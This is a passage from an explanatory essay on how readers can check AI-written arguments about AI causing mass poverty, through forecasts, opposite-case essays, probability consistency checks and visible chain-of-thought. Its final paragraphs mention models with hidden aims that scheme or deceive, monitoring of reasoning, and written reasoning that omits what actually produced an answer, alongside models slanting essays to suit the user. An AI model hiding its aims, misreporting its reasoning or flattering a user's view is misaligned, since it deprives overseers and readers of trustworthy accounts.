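A reader can ask the model for a probability on the resolvable claim. The answer might be a 60% chance that unemployment will be above 10% in 2035. She can't score this for years, but she can compare it with other forecasts now. In the survey of economists, the median forecast was 6% unemployment even with rapid AI progress. That doesn't prove the model wrong, but she should expect an explanation for the difference. Scoring has clearly helped researchers identify good short-term forecasters, but no study shows that it works over decades.

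Readers can test the argument by asking what would reverse its conclusion. A good answer would mention prices falling faster than wages, or governments sharing even a modest part of the gains from a much larger economy. The argument holds only if redistribution fails almost completely, and its single clause about owners doesn't establish that.

Psychologists found in the 1980s that people judged evidence less one-sidedly after considering how they would have judged it if it had pointed the other way. That is some reason to expect this step to help, but those people did the considering themselves, and a reader may just skim objections that a model lists.

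A reader can ask the model for the opposite case in a new conversation, so that the second essay isn't shaped to be consistent with the first. If she can't judge the essays' contents, having both should leave her view about where it started, because the model would have written both whichever was true. But she can use them to find where the two cases disagree. If the abundance essay says that voters will force governments to redistribute, she can check whether the poverty essay answers that.

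This step has the best experimental support, because human judges in debate experiments were more accurate after hearing both sides. But the questions in those experiments had known answers, and the debaters could respond to each other. Two separate essays may not address each other's arguments, and the reader may favour whichever she reads last.

A reader can test an AI's probabilities for consistency by asking, in separate conversations, for the overall chance of mass poverty and for the chance of each step in the argument. If the overall estimate is 60% but the steps multiply to 14%, either the other 46 points need an explanation or the estimate should be lower.

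Asking a model for each estimate about five times and averaging the answers would help separate a real contradiction from chance variation, which was large when Kauk asked models about extinction. Nobody has shown that removing contradictions makes a model's forecasts about AGI more accurate, and the model could remove them by changing the better estimate to fit the worse one.

**Readers can check the model's reasoning if the product shows it.** Many models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. In an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue that developers must keep this reasoning readable so that people can monitor AI for scheming and deception. They are concerned about models with hidden aims, which is a different problem from a one-sided essay.

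A reader can still learn something from a model's written reasoning. If it includes a decision to leave out falling prices because the user wants the case for poverty, she knows which omission to look for in the answer. She learns much less from reasoning that looks fair, because it may leave out what actually produced the answer, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warns.
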